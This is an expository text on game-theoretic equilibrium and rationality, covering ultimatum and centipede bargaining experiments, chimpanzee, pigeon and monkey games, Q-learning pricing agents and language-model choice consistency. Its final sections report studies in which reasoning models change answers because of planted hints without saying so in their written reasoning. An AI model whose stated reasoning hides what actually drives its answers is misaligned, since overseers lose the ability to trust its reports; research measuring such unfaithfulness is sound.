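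Roth and Erev gave their simulated players starting propensities based on the first two rounds in each country and then let them learn. Among the human subjects, the most common demand in round 1 was half the sum in every country. By round 10 it had risen to 60 percent in Israel and was still half in the United States and Slovenia, while demands in Japan had modes at 55 and 60 percent. In the simulations for Israel, the most common demand typically moved from 50 to 60 percent within about four rounds. In most simulations for Slovenia, it stayed at 50 percent for all 1,000 rounds. The differences between countries can therefore arise from different starting points, even if people learn in the same way everywhere.

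The same learners behave differently in a market. In the experimental version, usually nine buyers bid for an object worth 1,000 tokens to each of them, and one seller accepts or refuses the highest bid. Backward induction predicts that the seller will get everything or nearly everything. By round 10 this happened in all four countries, and between almost 40 and over 70 percent of bids were at the highest feasible prices. The simulated buyers reached the same outcome more slowly. After ten rounds only 8 to 38 percent of their bids were at the top price, and most bids reached it only after about a hundred rounds. People seem to have noticed something that the learning rule leaves out, perhaps that a buyer who is outbid should bid more.

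Adaptive agents reach equilibrium much more easily in the market because buyers compete. A buyer who bids low gets nothing as soon as somebody else bids higher, so every buyer stands to lose a lot by making a mistake. In the ultimatum game, responders keep offers high by mistakenly rejecting low ones, and they lose very little by doing so.

The results also depend on how long a simulation runs. In one version, the learners experiment a little and slowly forget the past. After 100,000 rounds from random starting points, the most common demand was 8 units in 80 of 100 simulations and had reached the predicted 9 in only 12. All five simulations that ran for a million rounds reached 9. In other versions, most simulations had not come close to 9 after 100,000 rounds. All versions looked much alike over the first hundred rounds, the period that resembles an experiment. Roth and Erev add that none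 of the yearly labour markets they had studied went more than fifty years without a major change of environment. A prediction that holds only after 100,000 rounds is of little use in such markets, which supports Elster's doubt that conditions stay stable for long enough.

### A pie that shrinks

Besides learning, a failure to look ahead may explain why people miss the prediction of backward induction. *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 2002) tested this with a bargaining game of up to three rounds. Elster uses the study as evidence that people seldom reason backwards unprompted. In the game, the first player proposes a division of 5 dollars. If the second player refuses, the amount shrinks to 2.50 dollars and the second player makes a proposal. If the first player refuses that, the amount shrinks to 1.25 dollars and the first player makes a final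 offer.

The game takes two steps of reasoning to solve. In the last round the first player could keep practically all of the 1.25. In the second round the second player would therefore have to offer her 1.25, which would leave him 1.25. So in the first round she needs to offer him only 1.25 and can keep 3.75.

Subjects made the following offers on average.

| Opponent | Average offer | Proposer keeps |
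|---|---|---|
| Another person | 2.11 dollars | 2.89 dollars |
| A computer known to play optimally | 1.84 dollars | 3.16 dollars |
| The same kind of computer, after instruction in backward induction | 1.22 dollars | 3.78 dollars |
| Prediction | 1.25 dollars | 3.75 dollars |

In a bargaining experiment by Johnson and colleagues, subjects offered other people 86 cents more than the equilibrium prediction. Offers fell by 27 cents when a computer replaced the other person, presumably because subjects had little reason to be fair to a computer. The remaining 59-cent gap disappeared once subjects had learned how to solve the game. The researchers conclude that limited calculation accounts for most of the original gap and fairness for some of it.

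They also had more direct evidence, from a computer screen that hid the size of the pie in each round until the subject chose to look at it. *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses* had also used this technique. Someone who reasons backwards has to look at the last pie early and study it for some time. Untrained subjects did not look at the amounts in the right order or for long enough. This method measures conscious evaluation in nearly the sense that Elster requires, because it records whether people gathered the information they would need to reason backwards, as well as what they chose.

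When trained subjects bargained with untrained ones, offers ended up at about $1.68, halfway between the prediction and $2.11. For the trained subjects, playing the solution was not the best choice against opponents who did not know it.

People also fail at backward induction when fairness cannot matter. In *A Pure Test of Backward Induction*, subjects played a race to 21, in which concern for the other player gives no reason to depart from the winning strategy. Prizes for reaching positions on the winning path, especially near the middle of the game, helped them discover the logic. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022) examined more than forty years of *The Price Is Right*, an American television show in which contestants take turns at a wheel. Contestants also failed at backward induction there, despite the large prizes, although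 their choices improved over the decades.

Limited calculation cannot explain refusals in the ordinary ultimatum game, however. A responder offered 1 dollar has no later rounds to think about. She chooses between the dollar and nothing, so if she refuses, the reason must be what she wants or a habit she brought to the game.

### Chimpanzees

If refusing low offers depends on human ideas of fairness, other animals might accept them. Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello (2007) gave chimpanzees a simplified ultimatum game. The proposer chose between two trays, each with ten raisins in a fixed division, and moved the chosen tray partway. The responder could then pull it within reach of both animals or leave it, in which case neither got anything. When proposers could choose between five raisins each and eight for themselves with two for the responder, they mostly chose the second option.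 Responders accepted almost every offer that gave them any raisins.

The chimpanzees thus came closer to the prediction than people do, but they did not need backward induction to do so. A proposer only had to choose the bigger pile for herself, and a responder only had to prefer two raisins to none. The equilibrium prediction therefore held for agents who may never have considered what their partner would do.

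Darby Proctor and colleagues (2013) came to a different conclusion. In their study of six chimpanzees, a proposer chose between a token that split food equally with a partner and one that gave the proposer most of it. Proposers chose the equal split more often when the partner had to pass the token on, and so could refuse, than when the partner had no say. The researchers interpreted this as a human-like sensitivity to fairness.

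No partner in this second study ever refused, though, so the proposers had no refusals to learn from, and the study gives no evidence that a chimpanzee will give up food to punish a bad offer. The two studies agree about responders but disagree about proposers. A difference in apparatus or training could explain the disagreement, since the earlier study used visible food and the later one used tokens.

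### Fairness or slow learning

Two main explanations remain for why people refuse low offers. People may dislike unfair treatment enough to give up money to punish it. In that case the responder's payoffs differ from the sums of money, and backward induction may predict refusal once it uses her actual payoffs. Or, as Aumann suggested, people may be following a rule that serves them well in ordinary life. They would then unlearn it only slowly in the laboratory, because refusing a low offer loses them so little money.

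Gale and colleagues object to fairness as an explanation because a theorist can choose a notion of fairness to fit almost any result, and because it leaves open where the notion came from. They cite an experiment by Binmore and others in which subjects made simultaneous demands, like the landlord and the tenant above. The experimenters first steered different groups towards different equilibria. Afterwards, the typical demand in a group predicted very well what its members called fair, so their ideas of fairness seem to have followed their behaviour. But this game had several workable agreements for people to settle on, and someone who adjusts her idea of a fair demand may still be angry enough to refuse an offer of a tenth.

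Behaviour in the best-shot game, which Vesna Prasnikar and Roth studied, is hard to explain with a simple fairness theory. Two players contribute in turn to a project that benefits both, and only the larger contribution counts. Backward induction predicts that the first will contribute nothing and the second will contribute 4 units, which leaves the first with 3.70 dollars and the second with 0.42. The second player could punish the first by also contributing nothing, and would lose only 42 cents by doing so. Yet when subjects knew both players' payoffs, every first player was contributing nothing before round 10, and the predicted outcome was the most common one.

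Slow learning can account for the difference between the two games. In Gale and colleagues' small ultimatum game, high offers are worth making if a third of responders refuse low ones. In a similarly small best-shot game, the first player gains by contributing only if about 89 percent of second players would punish her for not contributing. Few populations start with that many punishers, so first players stop contributing and second players have many chances to learn to accept this. Roth and Erev's learners also moved quickly towards the predicted outcome, at least in the first player's role.

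Supporters of fairness can reasonably reply that people care about intentions. In best-shot the players cannot reach a good equal division, so contributing nothing may not seem insulting, whereas a proposer who offers a tenth could easily have offered half. Theories that include intentions can therefore fit both games, but they give the theorist more of the freedom that Gale and colleagues complain about.

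An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing how often responders see low offers and who benefits from them. Suppose a responder follows the basic version of Roth and Erev's rule, with starting propensities that add up to 10, and at first refuses 60 percent of offers of one unit in ten. If she received only such offers, she would refuse about 40 percent of them after ten rounds and about 6 or 7 percent after a hundred. If she rarely received them, she would change much more slowly. If she instead refused because of a settled dislike of unfairness, her refusal rate would not fall in this way, however many low offers she saw.

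A test of why responders refuse low offers would pair some of them with people and others with a computer whose earnings go to nobody. If responders refuse in order to punish a greedy person, they should accept the computer's low offers from the start. If they are following a rule from ordinary life, they may refuse the computer's offers at first too, and stop as they gain experience. The experiment by Johnson and colleagues made this comparison only for proposers, in a more complicated game, and found some of each effect. Testing responders is more important, because a selfish proposer who expects refusals will make a decent offer whichever explanation is right.

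## Experiments with animals and people

Bargaining experiments do not settle whether people refuse low offers because they dislike unfairness or because they are slow to unlearn a habit. Players have little reason to consider fairness in games where one wins and the other loses, and animals can play these games for food or water. The animals never see a table of payoffs, so if their behaviour matches an equilibrium, they must have reached it without calculating it.

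### Chimpanzees at touch screens

Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014), in *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, seated mother-and-child pairs of chimpanzees at two touch screens. In each round, both animals pressed a square on the left or the right. The "matcher" got food if they pressed the same side, and the "mismatcher" if they pressed different sides. Only the matcher's rewards changed from game to game. In the second game, a match on the left was worth three times as much as a match on the right, as in the unequal pennies game, so in equilibrium the matcher should still press each side half the time, while the mismatcher should press right more often.

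| Value of a left match relative to a right match | Mismatcher's predicted share of right | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 3 | 75 percent | 73 percent |
| 4 | 80 percent | 79 percent |

The matchers stayed close to 50 percent throughout. Two groups of people played the third game for 400 rounds, also without being told their opponents' payoffs. They missed the predicted frequencies by 13.5 percentage points on average, while the chimpanzees missed them by 2. The gap remained when Martin and colleagues used only the chimpanzees' first 400 rounds. The group in Japan played for no money and the group in Bossou, Guinea, played for high stakes, but they behaved much alike, so money doesn't explain the gap.

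To explain the chimpanzees' play, Martin and colleagues fitted a version of fictitious play in which recent moves can count for more than old ones. The chimpanzees reacted more strongly than people to their opponents' latest moves. This part of the evidence is weaker because the analysis leaves out the quarter of chimpanzee sessions in which an animal pressed almost entirely on one side. The frequencies are also averages over many rounds. Learners whose play cycles around an equilibrium forever can produce the same averages, so the experiment supports the predicted mixing frequencies better than it supports the prediction that play settles down.

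Martin and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may have kept an ability to track opponents' behaviour that humans lost as their brains adapted to language, but experiments with pigeons make this explanation less likely.

### Pigeons and equal rewards

In *Like chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), pigeons (Columba livia domestica) match and Nash equilibrate*, Hachiga, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) had pairs of pigeons play the same games as the chimpanzees, and the pigeons also reached the Nash equilibrium. Their choices followed the matching law too, a regularity that psychologists have found in many species. According to *Spatial Generalization in Operant Learning*, an animal that follows this law divides its choices so that every action it uses brings the same average reward per choice.

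In the unequal pennies game, this is enough to produce the equilibrium if neither player can predict the other's next move, because each player's two actions are equally rewarding only when the other player mixes in the equilibrium proportions. If two pigeons keep using both keys, and each keeps shifting towards whichever key has rewarded it more until neither does, they can stop only at the equilibrium. Each bird responds only to its own rewards, but how often it uses each key ends up depending on the other bird's payoffs.

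Other pigeons came less close to equilibrium. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) Approach Nash Equilibrium in Experimental Matching Pennies Competitions*, Sanabria and Thrailkill (2009) studied two pairs of birds and varied the payoffs within each session. The birds adjusted to the changes but departed from optimal play in much the same ways as people do, and they were more inclined than people to repeat their previous choice. Their errors were described well by a linear learning model, in which a reward moves the probability of an action a fixed fraction of the way towards certainty. If the fraction is a tenth, one reward raises a probability of 50 percent to 55 percent.

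Dominated strategies are an easier test. Keller, in *Game theory without theory*, linked pigeons in separate chambers by computer, so that each bird's pecks changed the other's chances of reward. Pairs converged on the Nash equilibrium when the game had one that did not require randomising, and otherwise used both keys about equally. In *Prisoner's dilemma and the free operant*, Keller (2023) used the same method to put two pairs in a prisoner's dilemma, and all four birds soon gravitated to mutual defection, the game's equilibrium. His explanation is only that reward makes the rewarded action more frequent.

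Wild ducks reach an equilibrium as a group. In 1982 the zoologist David Harper reported an experiment in which two people stood apart on the bank of a pond in Cambridge and threw bread to a flock of 33 mallards. If one person throws twice as often as the other, the equilibrium has 22 ducks in front of that person and 11 in front of the other, since every duck then gets the same amount on average and none would gain by swimming across. The flock came close to this division in about a minute, before most of the ducks had eaten anything. They therefore cannot have learned it from their own rewards, and probably responded to how often bread hit the water. When both people threw equally often but one threw pieces twice as large, the ducks took several minutes to adjust. Stronger ducks also got more than their share, so individual ducks got different amounts even though the average was equal at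 the two places.

### Monkeys and the reason to randomise

An animal that earns the same from both actions seems to have no reason to mix them in any particular proportion. Lee, Conroy and colleagues (2004), in *Reinforcement learning and decision making in monkeys during a competitive game*, trained monkeys to play against a computer by moving their eyes to one of two targets. According to Krueger, Grafman and McCabe (2008), in *Neural correlates of economic game playing*, the computer used three strategies in turn:

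1. It chose each target at random half the time. The monkeys favoured one target, which cost them nothing, because every pattern earns the same against such an opponent.
2. It looked for a favourite target and exploited it. The monkeys moved to 50:50, but tended to repeat a choice that had won and abandon one that had lost.
3. It looked for patterns from one round to the next as well. The monkeys became harder to predict.

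This suggests an answer to the puzzle about indifference. The monkeys had no lasting preference for random play and randomised only as well as their opponent forced them to. So a mixed equilibrium is a poor prediction of play against an opponent who cannot exploit mistakes.

*Cortical mechanisms for reinforcement learning in competitive games* reports that a simple rule of repeating what has been rewarded accounts for the monkeys' departures from optimal play. Krueger and colleagues add that this rule did not explain how the monkeys adapted to each new computer strategy. In a version that Yale Daily News described, the computer was programmed to exploit this kind of learning, and the monkeys still increased their rewards over time by departing from it. Some of the monkeys may therefore be doing more than repeating successes, and they are not clear examples of agents that do not evaluate at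 all.

Dorris and Glimcher (2004), in *Activity in Posterior Parietal Cortex is Correlated with the Relative Subjective Desirability*, used an inspection game, in which an employee works or shirks and an employer inspects or does not. The employee earns 1 by working, 2 by shirking unnoticed, and nothing if caught. If catching a shirker is worth 1 to the employer and an inspection costs C, the employer breaks even on inspections exactly when the employee shirks with probability C. In equilibrium, the employee therefore shirks more often when the employer's inspection cost rises, and the employer inspects half the time regardless of the cost.

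Two thirsty monkeys played the employee for water against a computer employer, and eight people played against the same computer. Both species shirked more as the cost of inspection rose, and their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable. But their shirking rates changed less than the equilibrium predicts. At inspection costs of 0.1 and 0.3 both species shirked more often than predicted, and at 0.7 and 0.9 the monkeys shirked less often. Dorris and Glimcher suggest that the excess at low costs arises because an employee who works learns nothing about how often the employer inspects, and occasional shirking is a way to find out. They also point to imperfections in the computer and to the assumption that twice as much water is worth twice as much to a monkey.

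### Does equilibrium require consistent choice?

Elster requires a rational agent to rank its options consistently. An animal that equalises its rewards does not always maximise them, so the pigeon experiments raise the question of whether equilibrium play requires consistent ranking in general or only in the game being played.

Suppose that key B always gives a pigeon 4 grains per peck. Key A gives 10 grains per peck if the pigeon has not used it lately, and one grain less for every tenth of its recent pecks that went to A. A pigeon that equalises rewards will put six pecks in ten on A, so that both keys give 4 grains. If it put only three pecks in ten on A, it would get 7 grains per peck from A and 4 from B, or 4.9 on average. It doesn't do this because it doesn't account for how its own pecking lowers the reward from A.

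Sakai and Fukai (2008) proved in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* that any method leads to the matching law if it satisfies the condition for a maximum but ignores the effect of the animal's past choices on its present rewards. Nash equilibrium contains the same simplification, since it requires only that no player could gain by switching while everyone else's behaviour stays fixed. Ignoring the effect of past choices therefore does not undermine the prediction in the pennies game, although it means the pigeon earns nearly a grain less per peck at the two keys.

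*A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making* (Feher da Silva and Baldo, 2012) describes tasks at which people do worse than many other species. In these tasks, the winning option is random, but one of the two options wins more often. If the left option wins 70 percent of the time, many species choose it nearly every time and so win nearly 70 percent of the time. People tend to choose left about 70 percent of the time, and so win only about 58 percent of the time. Psychologists call this probability matching, but it breaks the matching law, because choices of left win more than twice as often as choices of right. Someone who looks for a pattern in a random sequence may make the same mistake in a pennies game, which would help to explain why pigeons came closer to equilibrium than people did.

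Animals can respond to price changes as the theory of demand requires, but this is weaker evidence of stable preferences than it appears to be. John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and their colleagues gave rats a limited number of lever presses to spend on two drinks. They then changed the terms so that each press bought more of one drink and less of the other, and adjusted the number of presses so that a rat could still get exactly what it had chosen before. The rats chose more of the first drink, as the theory requires. But Gary Becker had pointed out in 1962 that consumers who spend at random will also, on average, buy more of whatever becomes cheaper, because the same outlay now buys more of it.

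Honey bees are less consistent. In 1994 Sharoni Shafir offered them artificial flowers that differed in depth and in the amount of nectar, and some bees' preferences were circular, like those of Elster's shopper among the apples. Such a bee could still play a pennies game for drops of nectar from identical flowers, because she would only have to respond to more nectar and her inconsistency about depth would not matter. But if the outcomes of the game were the flowers that she ranks in a circle, no set of numbers could represent her payoffs, and the theory would have no equilibrium to predict. Equilibrium play therefore requires consistent preferences only over the rewards in that game. Experiments that reward their subjects with a single kind of food largely meet this condition, which is not guaranteed in the wild.

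### People who play only once

In 2001, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published a test of mixed strategies. According to *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China*, 50 subjects met in random pairs and played each opponent once. The payoffs below are in cents, with the row player's first. Only X changed between versions.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | X, 40 | 40, 80 |
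| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In equilibrium, the column player chooses left with probability 40/X, and the row player chooses top half the time, regardless of X. *Is Behavioral Economics Doomed?* (Levine, 2012) gives the observed frequencies.

| X | Top, predicted | Top, observed | Left, predicted | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 percent | 48 percent | 50 percent | 48 percent |
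| 320 | 50 percent | 96 percent | 12.5 percent | 16 percent |
| 44 | 50 percent | 8 percent | 91 percent | 80 percent |

The row players chose the option with their own largest prize, as intuition suggests, and the equilibrium prediction for them was almost as far off as it could be. They still chose well when X was 320, because top earned about 85 cents on average against the actual column players and bottom earned about 74. The column players chose left slightly more often than predicted, which was enough to make top the better choice for every row player. Levine suggests that some column players may have been generous, since choosing left when the row player chose top cost them 40 cents and gave the row player another 280.

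A single round gives players no chance to learn, so these results are evidence against the reasoning interpretation of equilibrium but not against the population interpretation. Jack Ochs had already tested repeated play in 1995. His row players still favoured the action with the larger prize after many rounds, though they chose it far less than 96 percent of the time. The people in Martin and colleagues' experiment were also well away from the equilibrium prediction after 400 rounds. Experience seems to reduce the influence of players' own payoffs on their choices, but not eliminate it.

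Some people play such games without reasoning about them. *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs* studied people who played matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma through touch alone. Q-learning, a rule that keeps a running estimate of each action's reward, can explain their equilibrium play when a cost for the movements themselves is added.

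### Elections, guesses and cycles

Levine describes equilibrium as a state in which nobody has anything left to learn, and he claims that standard theory "works remarkably well in the laboratory". His best evidence is a voting experiment that he published with Thomas Palfrey in 2007. They divided students into two teams of unequal size, with between 3 and 51 voters in all. Every member of the winning team got 37 cents, and the teams shared the prize if they tied. Each voter privately learned what it would cost her to vote, between nothing and 18.5 cents, and then voted for her team or abstained.

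In equilibrium, people vote if voting costs them less than a certain amount and abstain if it costs more. This threshold is hard to calculate because a voter's chance of changing the result depends on how many others vote, and Levine and Palfrey needed a computer to solve the equations. The students could not have done this in their heads, but each took part in 50 elections. Close results and wins by the smaller team were almost exactly as frequent as calculated, and Levine and Palfrey had no parameters they could adjust to improve the fit.

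Individual voters followed the predictions much less closely. Many voted when it wasn't worth the cost or abstained when it was. Total turnout still matched the predictions because these errors offset each other. When some people vote too readily, any one vote is less likely to decide the result, so others have more reason to abstain.

People also do better than the crudest learning rules. Levine describes a 2004 experiment by Angela Sutan and Marc Willinger in which five suppliers decided how much to produce before they knew the price. If every supplier had expected the last price to continue, the market would have swung for ever between a glut with a price of 0 and a shortage with a price of 100. Instead, after about ten periods, prices stayed in a narrow band near the Nash equilibrium price of 65.

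Repetition also moves play towards equilibrium in Rosemarie Nagel's guessing game, published in 1995. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. The average cannot exceed 100, so a guess above 67 makes no sense. If everyone sees this, a guess above 44 makes no sense either, and so on down to the equilibrium at 0. In the first round the average was about 37, so the target was about 25 and anybody who guessed 0 lost. Guesses then fell each round, but were still above 0 after four rounds. Players can move towards 0 without following this chain of reasoning. If they aimed at two thirds of the previous average, the average would fall from 37 to 25, then 16, then 11, and would drop below 1 after nine rounds.

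According to the theorems on learning, play in some other games should never settle, and an experiment with people supports this. In *Testing the TASP*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009) compared two versions of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy, called Dumb. Players in equilibrium use Dumb half the time in both versions, but learning should lead towards this equilibrium in the stable version and away from it in the unstable one. With high stakes, people used Dumb less in the unstable version, as the learning theory predicts, though they never stopped using it.

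In 2014 the same three economists had groups of eight people play rock-paper-scissors in continuous time and watch their earnings change as they played. When people could change strategy only gradually, play cycled clearly in the direction that learning models predict. In ordinary rounds with simultaneous choices, the cycles were weak or absent. Average play was fairly close to the Nash equilibrium in both cases, so someone who looked only at averages would have concluded that the equilibrium prediction held and missed the cycles.

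Hawk-Dove is a more favourable test because the theorems for it establish when play should settle. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2010), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, had people play it continuously for two minutes at a time. When all the players belonged to one population, they converged closely on the mixed equilibrium. When the same people were divided into two populations, they moved towards one population playing hawk and the other dove. Selection theory predicts this difference even though the payoffs were the same in both arrangements.

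### A growing pile of money

The centipede game is a hard test of backward induction. Two players take turns choosing whether to grab a pile of money or pass, and each pass doubles the pile. In the version that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran in 1992, the player who grabbed got 80 percent of the pile and the other got the rest. The table, taken from Levine's account, gives the shares of players who grabbed.

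| Move | Grabber gets | Other gets | Share who grabbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first player) | 0.40 dollars | 0.10 dollars | 8 percent |
| 2 (second player) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 49 percent |
| 3 (first player) | 1.60 | 0.40 | 75 percent |
| 4 (second player) | 3.20 | 0.80 | 82 percent |

If neither player grabs, the first gets 6.40 dollars and the second gets 1.60. By backward induction, selfish players should grab at the first move, but only 8 percent did.

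The 18 percent who passed at the last move gave up 1.60 dollars, and the other player received an extra 5.60. No later moves remained, so they must have been generous or confused. Their presence changes what a selfish player should do. At move 3, grabbing earns 1.60 dollars, while passing earns 0.18 × 6.40 + 0.82 × 0.80, or about 1.81 on average. At move 1, grabbing earns 0.40, while passing there and at move 3 earns about 1.02 on average. Against these opponents, a player who followed the prediction would have earned less than half of what she could have.

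So once we account for generous players, people grabbed too early rather than too late. Levine's explanation is that a player who grabs at the first move never sees how often others pass at the last move. The ultimatum game limits learning in the same way, because proposers who always offer half never find out whether responders would have accepted less.

### How small is a small loss?

For cases like this, Levine uses approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount, ε, by changing strategy. He proposes judging the theory by how much money players lose by not choosing the best reply, rather than by whether their choices resemble the equilibrium. In one set of ultimatum experiments, they lost an average of 99 cents out of ten dollars.

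By this measure, the centipede game is hardly a failure for the theory. From the percentages above, first players lost about 12 cents a game by not playing their best response, and selfish second players would have lost about 17 cents, out of the roughly $1.02 each could have earned. But the same allowance for small losses also permits the exact equilibrium, in which everybody grabs at once. A theory that fits both 8 percent and 100 percent of players grabbing at once has not predicted how people play. Levine accepts this, and says the problem with approximate equilibrium is that it makes too many predictions, not that they are false.

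Levine adds that we can tell beforehand where the predictions will be precise. In the Goeree and Holt game with X at 320, if losses are small, the row players could be doing almost anything, but the column players must be choosing left about 10 to 20 percent of the time. They chose it 16 percent of the time. This is a success, but Levine set ε, the loss allowed in an approximate equilibrium, from the losses that the subjects had suffered. Any behaviour can be made an approximate equilibrium by choosing ε afterwards, so his case would be stronger if he fixed ε before the experiment.

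McKelvey and Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium, from 1995, is more specific. It assumes that people make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, and that everyone correctly anticipates how often the others make them. If two actions pay U and u, the ratio of their probabilities is

exp(λ(U − u))

where λ measures how sensitive players are to payoffs. With λ at 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they approach an exact best reply. This describes individual voters in Levine and Palfrey's experiment well, and it correctly predicts that row players will lean towards their larger prize. It does worse with X at 44, where Levine finds that mistakes and generosity together account for only about half of the departure from equilibrium.

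How close people come to an equilibrium therefore depends on experience, the size of the stakes, and whether one player's error gives the others a reason to offset it or add to it. A voter who turns out too readily makes the next person less inclined to vote, so total turnout hardly changes. A player who passes at the end of the centipede game makes it profitable to pass at every earlier move, so a small minority can lead the whole group far from the predicted outcome.

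## Whether learned agents meet the three assumptions

Elster's three assumptions of conscious evaluation, consistent criteria and clear goals are easier to check in a computer program than in a pigeon, because researchers can inspect the program's internal workings but have to infer how a pigeon chooses from what it pecks. The most useful programs for this purpose are learned agents, whose behaviour comes from training on rewards or data rather than from hand-written rules. One kind, the Q-learner, is simple enough to understand completely. Language models, which learn from text and produce text, are much harder to interpret, even though they can give reasons for what they do.

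### The Q-learner's table

A seller that sets a price each day against one rival might keep a table of estimates. The table has a row for each situation, or state, the seller can distinguish, such as yesterday's pair of prices, and a column for each price it could set today. If each seller has 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 entries. As *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) explains, each entry is the current estimate of the total future rewards from setting that price in that state, with later rewards counting for less.

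Suppose the seller sets price a in state s, earns a reward r and finds itself in state s′. It then changes a single entry by a rule that *Learning to Charge More* (2025) credits to Watkins and Dayan (1992):

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α is the weight on the latest experience, and the discount factor δ is the weight on future profit relative to today's. The last term is the highest entry in the row for the new state. Let α be 0.15, the value in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), and let δ be 0.95. If the old entry is 40, today's profit is 3 and the highest entry in the new row is 50, the latest experience gives a value of 3 + 0.95 × 50 = 50.5. The new entry is 0.85 × 40 + 0.15 × 50.5, or about 41.6, and the other 3,374 entries do not change.

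The seller usually sets the price with the highest entry in the current row. Sometimes it picks a price at random, because it has no other way to learn what other prices would earn.

A seller that uses Q-learning seems to evaluate its options, since it compares estimates of what each price will earn. But its table of estimates does not record what the rival will do, which state will follow, or why an estimate is high. *Artificial Intelligence and Dual Contract* (2023) points out that Q-learning needs no prior knowledge of how actions lead to rewards and no explicit model of opponents.

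A Q-learner and a player who compares consequences respond differently when payoffs change. Take a Q-learner that counts only the current round's reward in a pennies game, with stored values of 3 for heads and 2 for tails, and suppose that heads now pays only 1. A player who compared consequences would switch as soon as it learned of the change. The Q-learner has to keep playing heads while its value for heads falls to 2.7, 2.4, 2.2, 2.0 and 1.9, so it switches only after five rounds at the lower payoff. If an estimate of future reward counted as an expected consequence, the Q-learner would meet the assumption, but so would anything that keeps a score for each action, including Roth and Erev's learners with their propensities, and the assumption would exclude very little.

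The Q-learner does much better on consistency. It gives each price in a row a number and ranks the prices by those numbers, so the ranking cannot form a cycle like the one in Elster's example of the shopper and her apples. Its ranking changes as it learns, however, so choices from different days may still form a cycle. Whether irrelevant details affect its choices depends on the designer. If the state includes the colour of the screen, the learner keeps separate rows for red and blue screens and may come to favour different prices in each.

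A learned agent's goal is clear, because the designer specifies it as the reward, but this does not guarantee that the agent will achieve it. Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning finds the best course of action for a single decision-maker in an environment whose rules stay fixed. *Artificial Intelligence and Dual Contract* notes that this guarantee is hard to extend to several learners, because each one's learning changes the results of the others' actions.

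*Learning to Charge More* proves the weaker result that, once several Q-learners have settled, a firm's estimate for the price it actually sets equals what it will earn if all the firms carry on in the same way. The result does not cover the prices the firm has rejected, but Nash equilibrium requires that none of those would earn it more. A Q-learner may therefore keep its price because its estimate for an alternative is outdated. Random experiments could correct the estimate, but designers usually make them rarer as learning proceeds.

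### Whether written reasoning drives the answer

Developers train a language model to predict text and then train it further, often with human feedback. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In a game, such a model may list the payoffs, guess what the other player will do and pick the best reply. Its written reasoning then contains the comparison of options that conscious evaluation requires. This is not evidence of subjective experience, which the assumption does not require.

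Elster also requires an agent's reasons to cause its action, and a model's written reasoning may fail this condition. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and others, 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and checking whether models that changed their answer because of a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Richard Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that acknowledged it.

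Richard Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on how developers trained a model than on its size. By counting keywords, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. These percentages are approximate, since in earlier work Young scored the same cases by three methods and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

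*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on standard test questions with no planted hints, though less of it in models trained to reason at length.

If a model uses a hint without mentioning it, its written reasoning is incomplete, but that reasoning may still have influenced the answer. Altering the reasoning tests its influence more directly. Young describes experiments by Lanham and others, who cut the reasoning of Claude models short or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task. A researcher could do the same in a game by changing a payoff in the model's written reasoning, but not in the game itself, and checking whether the model changes its move. This would serve the same purpose as the screen that Johnson and colleagues used to record which amounts people looked at. All the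 experiments on written reasoning described above used questions or puzzles, so they do not show how far that reasoning determines a model's choices in games.

### Consistent until someone rephrases the question

Economists often test whether someone's choices are consistent by giving them a budget and varying the prices. Suppose a shopper with 100 points buys 20 units of meat and 40 of tomatoes when meat costs 1 point and tomatoes cost 2. When the prices are reversed, she buys 40 of meat and 20 of tomatoes. Each time she could have bought the other basket for 80 points, so her two choices imply opposite preferences between the same baskets. Her score on the usual index is 0.8, because the contradiction disappears if a basket counts as rejected only when it costs less than 80 percent of the budget. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

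Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early model. The model divided 100 points between two goods at 25 sets of prices, and the researchers repeated this 100 times for each of four pairs of goods. The model's average scores ranged from 0.997 to 0.999, and people's from 0.963 to 0.985.

They then described the same budgets differently. When they gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point, the model's average score for dividing money with another person fell from 0.997 to 0.698. When they listed eleven possible baskets and asked for the best, its score for meat and tomatoes fell from 0.999 to 0.780. People's scores also fell, but by less. The test also cannot detect a cycle like the one among Elster's three apples unless two of the choices contradict each other, because with only two goods, choices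 that never contradict each other in pairs cannot form a longer cycle.

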